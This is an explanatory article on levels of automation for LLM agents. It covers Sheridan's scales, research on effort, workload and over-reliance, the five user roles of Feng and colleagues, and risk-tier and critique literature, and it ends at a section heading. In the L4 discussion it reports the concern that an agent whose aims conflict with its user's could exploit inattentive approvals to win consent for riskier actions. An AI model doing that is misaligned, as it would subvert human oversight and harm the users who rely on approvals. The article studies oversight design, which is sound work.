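# Levels of automation for LLM agents: how much the machine does, how much effort the person spends, and how far people rely on it

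## What a level of automation is, and how effort and reliance are measured

A level of automation is a grade for how much of a task a machine decides and does before a person must act. The usual scales run from the person doing nearly everything to the machine working alone. Researchers in human factors, the study of people at work with machines, have graded autopilots, process plants and medical equipment this way since 1978, and designers now grade LLM agents this way too.

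An LLM agent is a computer system built around a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Unlike a plain chatbot, which replies with text, an agent plans a task and carries it out with tools such as a browser, a code editor or a booking service. If someone wants a cheap flight from Boston to Lisbon, an agent can open the airline's site, type in the passenger's name and pay. It works in a loop: the model reads the goal, picks an action such as a click or a command, reads the result and picks the next action, until it treats the task as finished or stops for input from a person. A run may take five steps or several hundred, and the designer could make the agent wait for a person at any of them.

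Autonomy here means the extent to which an agent's designers intend it to work without the user's involvement. It is separate from capability, so a very capable model can run at a low level of autonomy if it has to ask before every step, and a poor one can run unattended.

What counts as automation changes over time. *Flight to the Future* (1997), a National Research Council report on air traffic control, uses the word only for functions that people used to carry out, wholly or partly. Once a machine has fully taken over a function for long enough, people stop calling it automation, as with a car's electric starter motor, which replaced the hand crank.

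### The ten levels

The best-known scale of automation comes from research on undersea vehicles. In the 1970s, commercial divers were dying in the North Sea at an alarming rate. The alternative was the teleoperator, an unmanned vehicle with cameras and a mechanical arm that an operator steered from a distance, but it was clumsy and its cameras failed in murky water. Computers had become small and cheap enough to take over some of the work, though nobody yet knew how to build a robot that could do all of it. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how an operator and a computer might share the job and listed ten ways to divide it.

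Most people who cite that list actually quote a shorter one, which Sheridan published in 1987 and the National Research Council reprinted. Here are paraphrases of both. At higher numbers, the machine does more and the person does less.

| Level | Sheridan and Verplank, 1978 | Condensed list, as in the National Research Council report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out | The computer gives no help |
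| 2 | The computer helps to work out the options | The computer lays out all the options |
| 3 | The computer also suggests one option, which the person may ignore | The computer narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not do it | The computer suggests one option |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and does it if the person approves | The same |
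| 6 | The computer selects an action and tells the person in good time to stop it | The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and must tell the person what it did | The same |
| 8 | It tells the person only if asked | The same |
| 9 | It tells the person only if it decides that the person should know | The same |
| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell anyone | The computer decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

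The two lists define level 1 differently. Sheridan and Verplank had a mechanical arm in mind, so at their level 1 the person makes every decision and a machine carries it out. On the later, condensed list, level 1 means the machine gives no help at all. A programmer who dictates an exact command and has an agent run it is therefore at level 1 of the 1978 list but has no obvious place on the condensed one. The condensed list also makes narrowing the options a separate level, which moves the single suggestion from level 3 to level 4. At the top level, only the 1978 computer can decide whether the job needs doing, but it may still choose to report.

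There are other versions of the list. PetroWiki's *Levels of automation*, an encyclopedia page for petroleum engineers, gives a revised one with eight steps under the same two names. Levels 5, 6 and 7 mean much the same thing on all three lists, so they are the safest to cite by number.

The levels also cover many of the choices that agent designers face. At level 5, the agent acts only if the user approves, so an agent that asks before each purchase buys nothing while its user is at lunch. At level 6, it goes ahead unless the user objects. At level 7, it buys without asking, and the user learns of the purchase from the receipt. From level 7 upward, the machine does no more of the work, and the levels differ in how much the user is told.

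The level a person configures may differ from the level at which the system actually runs, which this report calls the de facto level. For example, someone who sets an agent to level 5 but presses "approve" forty times without reading is running it at close to level 7.

The right level depends on the job, and the National Research Council did not try to choose one for all jobs. It gave the examples of an alarm clock, which most people would happily run at level 7 or above, and a babysitting robot, which they would keep at level 1 or 2.

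### Four stages in one flight booking

A single number for the level of automation doesn't show which part of the work the machine has taken over. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split the work into four classes of function: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. Each can be automated to a different level.

A single flight booking can involve very different levels of automation, rated here on the condensed list. A traveller asks an agent for a flight from Boston to Lisbon on a Monday in May. The agent searches six travel sites without asking and then reports which ones it visited, so it gathers information at level 7. It works out the full price of each ticket with baggage and discards every itinerary with a connection under an hour. It mentions the discarded itineraries only if the traveller asks, so its analysis is at level 8. It then shows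 three flights and leaves the choice to the traveller, which is level 3. Once the traveller has chosen, it fills in the form and waits for approval before it pays, which is level 5.

The company that sells this agent would probably describe it as one that asks before it buys, which is accurate only for the last stage. Before that, a filter at level 8 removed two hundred flights and left the traveller three to choose from. The removed flights may have included a much cheaper one with a fifty-minute connection that the traveller would gladly have risked, but the traveller could not choose it because they never knew of it.

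Even four numbers don't fully describe a level of automation. Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, a paper for the US Air Force, also uses a travel example. Telling a subordinate "Get me to LAX on Monday" delegates more than telling them which website to use, to prefer a non-stop flight and to add a car and a hotel. Miller calls this the level of abstraction, meaning how broad a task the person can hand over at once. Authority is a separate dimension, and covers whether the subordinate must come back for approval. Autonomy also depends on resources. A subordinate who may commit $5,000 of the company's credit has more autonomy than one who must ask about anything over $100.

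According to Miller, Sheridan's ten levels describe authority but little of what the machine is doing. In an LLM agent, the three dimensions correspond roughly to the wording of the request, the permission setting, and the accounts and cards the agent can access. A user can raise one without changing the others. Authority can also vary within a single job. In Miller's drone mission, the automation might need approval to launch an aircraft, have full authority to fly it to the target, and only recommend how to photograph the target.

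### What happens to people as the level rises

The case against automating as much as possible goes back at least to Bainbridge (1983), who described the "ironies of automation" in process plants. Designers automate because they regard human operators as unreliable and inefficient, but operators then have to cope with the designers' mistakes and do whatever the designers could not work out how to automate. Most of the remaining work is watching a machine that nearly always works and taking over when it doesn't. People are bad at watching when nothing happens, and their manual skills fade without practice. They then have to take over when the plant is in an abnormal state, which calls for more skill than usual. As automation improves, it therefore depends more on operators at critical moments, even though they are less prepared to take over.

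The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review for the US military, points out that people automate a task so that they can do something else, and their attention then goes to that other task. When an agent works on its own for twenty minutes, the user is tempted to answer email, and the more reliable the agent has been, the safer that feels.

Linda Onnasch and colleagues measured the trade-off in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments from areas such as aviation and process control. They called it the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has farther to fall. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation, where a higher level or a later stage counted as more automation. Within each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions by degree of automation, with manual work at zero, and again by a measure of how people did. They then calculated how well the two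 rankings agreed using Kendall's tau, which runs from −1, where the measure always falls as automation increases, to +1, where it always rises.

While the automation worked, more of it went with better performance, with an average tau of +0.51 over 16 experiments. When it broke down completely and people had to do the job by hand, more automation went with worse performance (−0.34 over nine experiments). People's awareness of what was going on also declined with more automation (−0.29 over eleven). Reported workload fell too, but the average was only −0.24, at the edge of statistical significance, and the results varied across the twelve experiments. More automation reduced workload in six, had no relation to it in four, and markedly increased it in two.

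That disagreement persists in research on cars that steer themselves under supervision. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) report that some earlier studies found the workload suboptimal, while others found it about the same as in manual driving. Because supervision takes effort, a person who does it carefully may save very little.

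The most quoted result of the 2014 analysis comes from six of its experiments, in which automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In those six, the routine benefit rose to +0.68 and the figure for performance after a breakdown dropped to −0.90. Onnasch and colleagues concluded that people who still choose their own actions stay much better prepared to take over. This is plausible, and it matters for agents because an agent by definition chooses actions. But the −0.90 is weak evidence, because only two of the six experiments tested people after a breakdown and the researchers picked out the six after seeing the data.

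In the pooled data, each step up in automation appeared to improve routine performance but reduce performance after a failure, and no medium level avoided this trade-off. Earlier work had suggested that medium levels gave most of the benefit with little loss. The National Academies committee similarly concluded that intermediate levels keep people better informed than full automation does, but generally not well enough to solve the problem.

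Researchers disagree about how far these results apply to real workplaces. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments, and many of the tasks were simplified simulations. Jamieson and Skraaning share the view that complex technical systems differ in kind from simple ones, so no one can deduce their emergent behaviour from laboratory averages. They later tested the trade-off with professional operators in a nuclear control-room simulator and did not find it.

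Christopher Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in 2020 that the experiment was not a proper test because it didn't measure routine performance, which is half of the trade-off. They also objected to the experimenters' choice of automation and their method of assessing awareness, suspected that the sample was too small, and pointed out that the operators' own ratings did fit the lumberjack pattern. The missing routine measure is the most damaging objection. The reply shows that one negative result is weak but provides no positive result from a comparable setting, so the original question remains open.

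Other researchers object to the scales themselves. According to the National Academies report, some critics say that levels lack a scientific basis, fix the division of labour in advance and treat people and machines as interchangeable. David Kaber and Mica Endsley, who helped develop such scales, answer that levels can change from minute to minute and that they give a definite meaning to the vague word "semi-autonomous". Kaber also has doubts, though. EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* lists some of the complaints he gathered in a journal debate, including that a level doesn't specify who is responsible for the outcome. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) replied that simplifying the trade-off model in some places and elaborating it in others could address some of Kaber's concerns about its use in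 design.

Shneiderman (2020) treats automation and human control as two separate axes rather than opposite ends of a single line, and argues that designers should aim high on both. An agent that works unattended for an hour, but records every change and lets its user undo any of them, would score well on both. Shneiderman quotes Sheridan as saying that people took the ten levels more seriously than expected.

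A further gap for LLM agents is that "failure" in the 2014 analysis meant the automation stopped and a person had to take over by hand. Agents do sometimes stop, but often they finish the job and return something that looks right but is wrong, with no alarm to alert the person. The laboratory results give a reason to expect trouble at high levels of automation, but little basis for estimating how much, or for predicting whether people will notice an error in work that looks correct.

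### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting the machine's output or action when it is wrong, or worse than what the person would have done. Under-reliance means rejecting, redoing or altering the machine's work when it is right or better. Both terms describe behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude. Researchers call trust calibrated when people trust the machine where it is right and distrust it where it is wrong.

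Over-reliance gets most of the attention because it produces accidents. Under-reliance is harder to see because an editor who rewrites a good paragraph looks diligent, and no one reports the wasted half hour. Time spent checking counts as effort, not as under-reliance, so someone who spends ten minutes verifying a correct answer and then uses it has relied on it appropriately.

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer et al., 2023) describes a way to measure both for one-shot advice. A participant answers a question alone, sees the machine's answer, and then gives a final answer. Only two kinds of case provide information about reliance.

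- The participant was wrong at first and the advice was right. The share of these cases in which the participant switches to the right answer is the *relative AI reliance*. A low share means under-reliance.
- The participant was right at first and the advice was wrong. The share of these cases in which the participant holds firm is the *relative self-reliance*. A low share means over-reliance.

Suppose someone answers 100 questions, sees a machine's advice on each, and can then change the answer. On 40 questions the first answer is wrong and the advice is right, and the person switches on 28, or 70%. On 20 the first answer is right and the advice is wrong, and the person keeps the first answer on 15, or 75%. The other 40, where both were right or both were wrong, are not counted. Someone who always accepted the advice would score 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, and someone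 who always ignored it would score the reverse. Accuracy alone can miss this difference, because always accepting the advice gives high accuracy when the advice is usually right.

Nearly every assumption in this design fails for agents. The user usually has no first answer, because people ask an agent to book a flight or fix a bug so that they don't have to work out the solution themselves. Requiring them to work it out first would remove the saving in effort that made the agent worth using. Without a first answer, an experimenter can't tell whether the user switched answers or kept their own.

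The unit of measurement is also wrong, because advice is a single answer that is right or wrong, while an agent's run is a chain of steps. A bad assumption at step 12 may spoil steps 13 to 60, or it may not matter. Besides accepting or refusing, users can edit the plan, interrupt the agent, or take over briefly and hand the work back. Some tasks, such as writing an itinerary or a short story, also have no answer key.

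Wrong advice does no harm until someone acts on it, but an agent at level 7 acts before telling the user, so the user has no chance to reject a wrong decision first. Researchers can instead use cruder measures, such as planting an error and counting how many people catch it, or recording how often people approve an action they should have refused. These measures detect over-reliance better than under-reliance, because a planted error has a known right response, while judging whether rework was needless requires a comparison with what the agent would have delivered if the user had left it alone.

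### Two questionnaires

Researchers mostly measure how hard a task felt by asking the people who did it. The standard questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. Hart and Staveland developed it from 16 experiments, ranging from simple mental tasks to aircraft simulation, in which people rated ten factors that might contribute to workload. Their scale combines six factors: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, the person's own view of how well the task went, effort and frustration.

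The person rates each of the six dimensions on a line from 0 to 100. In the full version, the person also compares all fifteen possible pairs of dimensions and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. A dimension's weight is the number of times it was picked, from 0 to 5, and the total score is the weighted average of the ratings. Many researchers skip the pairs and take a plain average, so scores from two studies are not always comparable.

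A low NASA-TLX score can mean that the tool works well or that the user has stopped paying attention. Someone who approves everything without reading it feels little mental demand and no frustration, at least until a missed mistake causes problems. Researchers therefore learn more from the score when they report it beside a measure of errors.

Ease may not be the goal in writing, drawing or music, so researchers often use the Creativity Support Index (CSI), which Erin Cherry and Celine Latulipe published in full in 2014. It borrows the structure of the NASA-TLX, with six dimensions and fifteen paired comparisons, and gives a score out of 100. The dimensions are exploration, expressiveness, immersion, enjoyment, collaboration, and whether the results were worth the effort. A high score means that the tool supported the person well. It doesn't measure the quality of the work, so researchers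 need readers to judge a poem, for example.

A system can do well on one instrument and poorly on the other. One that writes the whole story demands much less mental effort from its user but may leave them little room for expression. A demanding tool can still score well on the CSI if people feel the effort went into something of their own.

### A simple sum for effort

Questionnaires measure how work felt. For how long it took, a rough sum helps to show where the minutes go. The formula and all the numbers in it are this text's own illustration, with no measured data behind them:

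effort = specifying + (number of approvals × time for each) + checking + (chance of error × repair time)

Specifying is the time it takes to tell the agent what to do. Checking, or verification effort, is the time spent looking over the finished work. The last term is the average repair time per run, taken over many runs. If one run in ten needs a 20-minute repair, the average is two minutes.

Take a task that needs 60 minutes by hand.

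| Way of working | Specifying | Approvals | Checking | Expected repair | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each step | 5 | 30 × 0.5 = 15 | 5 | 0.1 × 20 = 2 | 27 |
| Leave unattended, then check | 8 | 0 | 15 | 0.3 × 30 = 9 | 32 |
| Leave unattended, don't check | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Both careful ways of working save about half the time, but the higher level of automation takes more effort from the person than the lower one. An unattended agent needs fuller instructions because nobody will be there to answer its questions. The person hasn't watched the work being done and has to reconstruct what happened, so checking takes three times as long. Mistakes are also more frequent because no one stopped them along the way, and they are harder to fix because later steps have built on them.

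Small changes can erase the difference. If each approval takes 40 seconds instead of 30, step approval also takes 32 minutes. If a better summary of the agent's work cuts checking from 15 minutes to 10, the unattended run drops to 27. Longer jobs also favor the unattended run, because the number of approvals grows with the number of steps, while the final check may not get longer. These totals count all minutes equally, but fifteen minutes of checking in one sitting is probably easier to live with than thirty half-minute interruptions with waiting in between.

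Now suppose that the person clicks through the thirty approvals in five seconds each. The approvals then take two and a half minutes, and the total seems to fall to 14.5 minutes. But the 10% chance of error depended on someone reading the requests. If nobody does, the de facto level of automation is higher, and the chance of error goes back towards 30%. The person still plans only a five-minute check at the end, which is too short now that they haven't followed the work.

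The unchecked agent in the last row takes by far the least time, at 8 minutes, but 30% of its runs pass an error on to whoever uses the result. Whether skipping the check is reckless depends on how much harm those errors do. If a missed error wastes 80 minutes of someone's time, the average loss is 24 minutes a run, which brings the unchecked agent's total to 32 minutes, the same as the checked agent's. The loss will be far smaller for a list of restaurants, so skipping the check is sensible there. Errors in a payroll file could do many times more harm, and it would fall on people who never saw the agent at work.

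## Five user roles: an automation scale for AI agents

The ten levels describe how a person and a computer share one decision. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) proposed a shorter scale for agents, with each level named after the user's role: operator (L1), collaborator (L2), consultant (L3), approver (L4) and observer (L5). Higher numbers mean more automation, as on the older scale, whereas the Human Agency Scale, covered in the next section, runs the other way.

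In this scale, the "user" is whoever makes the initial request, which can be another agent. When a chatbot passes a medical question to a specialist agent, the chatbot is the specialist's user.

### One request, five agents

Feng and colleagues imagine a single agent and change only its level. It runs on a strong model that can operate a computer through the screen, and it can browse the web, run code and write documents. At every level, the user asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

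| Level and user's role | Who plans | Who acts | How the user can intervene | Products placed there, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, operator | The user | The user, while the agent does small jobs on request | The agent does nothing until the user calls on it or approves its suggestion | ChatGPT Canvas, Microsoft Copilot, IdeaSynth |
| L2, collaborator | Both | Both, in parallel | Edit the plan or the work directly, or take over at any point | OpenAI Operator, Cocoa, Co-Gym |
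| L3, consultant | The agent, with the user's comments | Mostly the agent | Pause it, comment, or ask for changes, perhaps with no way to take over | Gemini Deep Research, Replit Agent, GitHub Copilot Agent |
| L4, approver | The agent | The agent | Approve or refuse certain actions, supply passwords, and choose beforehand what needs approval | SWE-agent, Manus, Devin |
| L5, observer | The agent | The agent | Read the log or switch the agent off | Voyager, The AI Scientist |

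At L1, the user runs the research. The agent suggests queries when the user opens a search engine, summarises a report when they click a button, and offers to complete their code when they chart data in a code editor. The agent may be able to plan the whole project, but it leaves that to the user. Feng and colleagues think this level suits high-stakes expert work and people who want to learn the skill.

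At L2, the agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. In the example, the agent reads and summarises articles while the user handles the hypotheses and data analysis, and both add their findings to a shared document. When the agent hits a paywall, it reports this and the user tells it to skip the article. If the agent starts inventing references, the user can take over its work. OpenAI's Operator, which uses a web browser, is an L2 agent.

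The user loses that direct control at L3. At L2 they can delete a step from the plan themselves, but at L3 they have to tell the agent, which then writes a new plan. The user in the example doesn't want any data collected until they have seen the research questions, so the agent removes the data collection step. Later it asks which areas of the literature to explore further and asks the user to check its references. This only works if the agent asks at the right moments and has some idea of what the user knows.

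At L4, the agent shows the user its plan for information only. It skips articles it can't open, picks a dataset, and returns to the user when an analysis tool requires an access key. Before writing the report, it asks the user to confirm that it should be a casual document in bullet points. An L3 agent might have asked what the user wanted from the report, but this one has already decided and needs only approval. Feng and colleagues worry that users will approve requests without reading them. They also raise the possibility that an agent whose aims conflict with the user's could exploit this to gradually win approval for riskier actions.

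The L5 agent delivers a finished report with its own code and figures. When something blocks it, it keeps trying or finds a way around the problem. The user's only control is an emergency off-switch, so an agent that accepts a correction halfway through is not at L5. Both examples in the table are research systems. Feng and colleagues concede that the risks at this level may outweigh the benefits in most cases, since small errors compound when nobody steps in. They think L5 may be justified when the material is so complex that a user's corrections would make the result worse, or when the agent works in a closed environment such as a simulation.

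The product column will go out of date faster than the rest of the scheme because it is based on public releases and demos from mid-2025. Many agents also have more than one setting, so a product's level depends on how someone has set it up. For example, if a user turns on auto-approve, the agent stops asking about each action and the same product moves up the scale.

### Is autonomy a free choice?

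The essay's main claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. Its main support is a running example in which the model, the tools and the computer stay the same while the user's role changes five times. The example shows that a developer can limit a capable agent's autonomy. It is less convincing as evidence that a developer can give a less capable agent more autonomy, because an agent has to be good at research before anyone would want its unattended report. Feng and colleagues say a less capable agent can work autonomously on simple, well-defined tasks. This is true, but by saying so they concede that capability limits how much autonomy is sensible.

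They also separate autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it may have a lot of autonomy if it processes figures in the background all day with nobody watching. An agent that has dozens of tools but keeps asking its user for advice has more agency and less autonomy.

Distinguishing agency from autonomy gives a company worried about an agent's payments two remedies. It can take away the agent's payment card, which reduces its agency, or make the agent ask before each payment, which reduces its autonomy. Only taking away the card still works when the user approves everything without looking.

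Feng and colleagues propose *autonomy certificates* as one use for the scale. A government institute, nonprofit or company would certify the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer would submit a working agent with an "autonomy case", meaning evidence that the agent does not exceed the claimed level, and the certifier would run private tests. A new tool or environment would require renewing the certificate. Certificates could also help people who combine agents from several developers, because a team of only L1 agents would wait for orders and a team of only L5 agents might hardly communicate.

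The essay suggests finding an agent's level with an "assisted evaluation". The tester first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If the agent reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as L5. If not, the tester adds the kind of help typical of L4, such as approvals, then the feedback typical of L3, and so on until the agent passes.

This procedure conflicts with the essay's own claim. Suppose two agents have no user controls except an off-switch, and the pass mark is 70%. If one completes 80% of the tasks alone and the other 40%, the first is rated L5 and the second lower, although their users have the same control over them. An agent that stops and waits for approval would also fail the first round. A low grade could therefore mean that the agent defers to people or that it is bad at the job, and a certifier needs to know which.

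### Five roles beside ten levels

The table below applies Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 definitions to what the agent does in the running example.

| Role | What the agent does | Nearest of the ten levels | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, operator | Summarises on command, suggests queries, acts on approved suggestions | 1 to 5 | One role covers half of the old scale |
| L2, collaborator | Drafts a plan for the user to edit, then does its own share | 3 to 5 for the plan, 6 or 7 for its share | The user does the rest by hand, and the 1978 list has no level for work without a computer |
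| L3, consultant | Revises the plan on request, then works and asks for advice | 5 for the plan, 6 or 7 for most steps | No old level covers a machine that asks an open question |
| L4, approver | Picks sources and data, waits for a yes on a few matters | 7 or 8 for most steps, 5 for those few | One role combines levels that are not even adjacent |
| L5, observer | Does everything and keeps a log | 7 or 8 | It stops short of 10, because the user decided that the job needed doing |

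Most of these mismatches arise because the old scale grades a single decision, while an agent makes hundreds. Say the L4 agent makes 300 choices while preparing the report, 297 of them at level 7, and asks for approval on the other three. Its average level is 6.98, but this average isn't useful because the user's influence depends on which three choices need approval. In the example, the agent asks about bullet points but chooses the dataset on its own, although the dataset affects the report's conclusions far more. An agent that asked about the dataset and chose the bullet points itself would also be at L4, but its user would have much more say over the findings.

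Feng and colleagues avoid the averaging problem by grading the whole arrangement, but this loses that detail. They do ask how an agent could know which actions are consequential enough to need approval, but they don't answer the question.

A second group of researchers has made its own alignment, which serves as a check. Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues (2026), in *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering*, offer a general template for describing how people and agents divide software work. They grade an agent by whether it may carry out a task, split it into parts, start new tasks, and change how the team works together. Here are their five levels, with the ranges they give on the old scale:

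| Level | Authority | Old scale |
|---|---|---|
| AL0, passive tool | None | 1 |
| AL1, suggestive assistant | May only suggest | 2 to 4 |
| AL2, delegated executor | Carries out assigned tasks | 5 to 6 |
| AL3, proactive actor | Also splits tasks and starts subtasks | 6 to 7 |
| AL4, autonomous orchestrator | Also reorganises the collaboration | 8 to 10 |

Hasan and colleagues offer their ranges only as an interpretive guide, and the ranges have the same problem. Level 6 falls within the ranges for two of their levels. At AL3, people still approve critical decisions, but approval before action is level 5, which is outside the range given for AL3. Like an L4 agent, an AL3 agent works at one level most of the time and drops to a lower one for important matters.

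The two alignments differ at the top. An AL4 agent can start work that nobody asked for, so Hasan and colleagues extend its range to level 10. Feng's scale has no separate level for such initiative, because every job on it begins with a user's request. An agent that tidies a customer database unprompted would have the same grade, L5, as one that a user told to tidy it.

Hasan and colleagues also show agents changing level within a single tool, in which AI agents play the members of a software team. When the team writes requirements, the "product owner" agent produces the draft and is at AL2, and the "developer" and "quality assurance" agents only make suggestions and are at AL1. When the team then ranks the requirements, the developer and quality assurance agents produce their own rankings and move up to AL2. Hasan and colleagues conclude that autonomy depends on the task, the context and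 the pattern of collaboration, and is not a fixed property of the agent. Their analysis covers only this tool and includes no data on how its users behaved, but the conclusion also applies to the flight-booking agent.

### Grading the machine's role instead

Feng and colleagues borrowed the idea of roles partly from Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, whose *Levels of AGI* (2024) grades progress towards artificial general intelligence. That framework includes a scale of autonomy, but it names the AI's role rather than the user's, rising from tool to consultant, collaborator, expert and agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of ways to evaluate agents, covers both scales.

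The two scales use some of the same words for different people. In the DeepMind scale, the consultant is the AI, which waits for the user to call on it, and the user is in charge. In Feng's scale, the consultant is the user, and the agent is in charge. As a result, "consultant" comes below "collaborator" on the DeepMind scale and above it on Feng's. A company that advertises a consultant-level agent could mean either of two very different products.

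The two scales also treat capability differently. Morris and colleagues tie the levels of the DeepMind scale to capability, so a more capable system makes higher levels possible. Feng and colleagues object that this suggests powerful models belong only at the top levels, when they may be just as useful to someone who wants to stay in charge. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because a system that makes a higher level possible doesn't have to be used at that level. The DeepMind scale is more useful for assessing what a system could take on, while Feng's is more useful for identifying what its developer has left to the user.

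### From a level to a risk tier

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) uses Feng's five levels in a tool for risk officers. It assigns L1 and L2 to low risk, L3 and L4 to medium, and L5 to high. The assessor then scores the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve further dimensions, including how sensitive its data are, how many people a mistake could affect and whether anyone could undo it. A 3 on any dimension puts the agent in the high tier, whatever its average score, and so does L5. The tier determines the recommended controls, which range from documentation and logs at the lowest tier, through a kill switch, to outside validation at the highest.

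The level seems to add little to the other scores, because one of the twelve dimensions already measures autonomy. An agent scores 1 if a person must be involved in every action, 2 if it acts but a person can intervene, and 3 if it runs with no live oversight. An L5 agent would normally score 3, which puts it in the high tier, and an L3 or L4 agent would normally score at least 2, which is enough for medium. An L2 agent does its share of the work without asking about every action, so it should also score 2 and be rated medium, although the five-level mapping calls it low-risk.

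The automation scale doesn't measure harm, so adding the other eleven dimensions is sensible. An L1 assistant with access to regulated medical records is in the high tier because of the records, however closely its user directs it. Liu and colleagues demonstrate the method on an illustrative example, but testing whether the tiers predict harm would require records of actual incidents.

### The case against one number

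Objections to levels are older than LLM agents. *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, has a section titled "Defining Levels of Autonomy is Not Useful". The Board had seen the armed services spend time and money arguing over definitions and turning Sheridan's levels into development plans, with each level as the next milestone. It thought they had misread Sheridan. His levels described how a person and a machine share the work at a given moment, but planners treated them as steps of increasing difficulty and assumed that a vehicle would stay at one level for a whole mission. In practice, a mission consists of many functions, often running at once, and the division of labour can differ between functions and change during the mission.

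The committee also thought that levels drew attention to the computer and away from the people around it. Its report mentions that a single combat air patrol by unmanned aircraft commonly had 170 people supporting it. The committee proposed that designers instead look at a system in three ways: by who is using it, from the pilot up to the mission commander; by phase of the mission; and by what each gain makes worse elsewhere, as when an efficient plan is hard to revise after conditions change.

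*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) quotes the Defense Science Board at length and endorses its argument, so the two are not independent verdicts. The article's own main contribution is to divide autonomy into *self-sufficiency*, which is how well a machine can manage without help, and *self-directedness*, which is how free it is from outside control. The early Mars rovers could do more by themselves than NASA allowed. A mistake would have been so costly that a large team of engineers directed them closely. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. The opposite error is to give a machine more freedom than its competence justifies.

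They add that levels don't always form an order, since it may be unclear which of two actions is more autonomous. They also object that levels describe how to divide up work, when much of the difficulty is in working together. A machine that does its share well but can't show its operator what it is doing, or when it will finish, is hard to work with at any level.

Feng's scale avoids some of this. It starts from the user's role, so it takes the user into account, and Feng and colleagues state that more autonomy does not simply mean a better agent. They separate autonomy from capability, which is close to Bradshaw's split, and their scale covers only self-directedness. A company that knows its agent is at L4 therefore still has to find out whether the agent is good enough to work at that level.

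The objection about order is harder to answer. An L3 agent might consult its user on every paragraph, while an L2 agent's user could take over at any time but never does. The L3 agent is rated higher, yet its user is much more involved. Feng and colleagues define autonomy by how much the design involves the user, but they distinguish L2 from L3 partly by which controls exist. If the user ignores those controls, the agent in practice operates well above its official level.

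Kaber and Endsley reply that levels can change from minute to minute. This answers the complaint about fixed roles, but it makes "an L4 agent" shorthand for an agent that is at L4 some of the time. The 2022 National Academies report goes further and says that Kaber and Endsley refute the critics, but Endsley chaired the committee that wrote it, so this is not an independent judgement. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to Kaber, wrote that in twenty years of realistic simulator studies, human-factors models had been of little use in predicting performance. They agreed with Kaber that the field should abandon artificial laboratory tasks.

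The critics are right that levels are poor predictors, at least of reliance. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) provides some of the clearest evidence. It reviews experiments in which AI helped people analyse data, and it looks at automation bias, a form of over-reliance in which people tend to follow a machine's recommendation over their own judgement. Many of the systems worked at level 4 of the condensed list, where the computer suggests one option and the person accepts or rejects it. Even at that level, studies disagreed about whether experts showed the bias. For example, an experiment with ophthalmologists found it, but another study of professionals did not.

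Across levels, Ziadeh and Knoche count nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not, although their breakdown of the nine adds up to ten. In that breakdown, five studies gave paid online workers tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Two gave people with relevant expertise work that did not match their jobs. The remaining three tested experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of bias. All four studies that found no bias also tested experts on tasks from their own field.

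Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the bias came from participants who had no reason to check the suggestions. They reached this explanation after seeing the results, and online workers differ from doctors in more than motivation. Many of the biased results also came from predictions about the future, which are harder to check than a diagnosis. But the experiments at level 4 gave people the same formal choice, to accept or reject a suggestion, so the level can't explain why some people checked the suggestions and others didn't.

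## The Human Agency Scale: a worker survey and a benchmark

Unlike most automation scales, the Human Agency Scale goes up as the person, not the machine, does more. At H1 the agent does everything, and at H5 it can't work without continuous human involvement. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) introduced the scale in *Future of Work with AI Agents* because they thought the usual ones, such as the levels for self-driving cars, start from what the machine does.

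| Level | Definition | Answer offered to workers in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | The agent handles the task alone | No collaboration needed |
| H2 | The agent needs a little human input to do its best | Limited |
| H3 | Agent and person are equal partners and do better together than either would alone | Moderate |
| H4 | The agent can't complete the task without human input | Considerable |
| H5 | The agent can't function without continuous human involvement | Essential |

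Shao and colleagues count H1 and H2 as automation and H3 to H5 as augmentation, where the technology helps a person rather than replacing them. They don't consider higher levels inherently better.

The definitions describe what a task needs from a person, whereas Feng's five user roles describe how a developer has divided the work. A task's H level therefore changes when agents improve. The same tax return might be at H4 with a weak agent and H2 with a strong one, even if both agents give their users the same controls. H3 also requires that the person and agent do better together than either does alone, so checking whether a task is at H3 would mean comparing the work of the person, the agent and the pair.

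### What workers and experts chose

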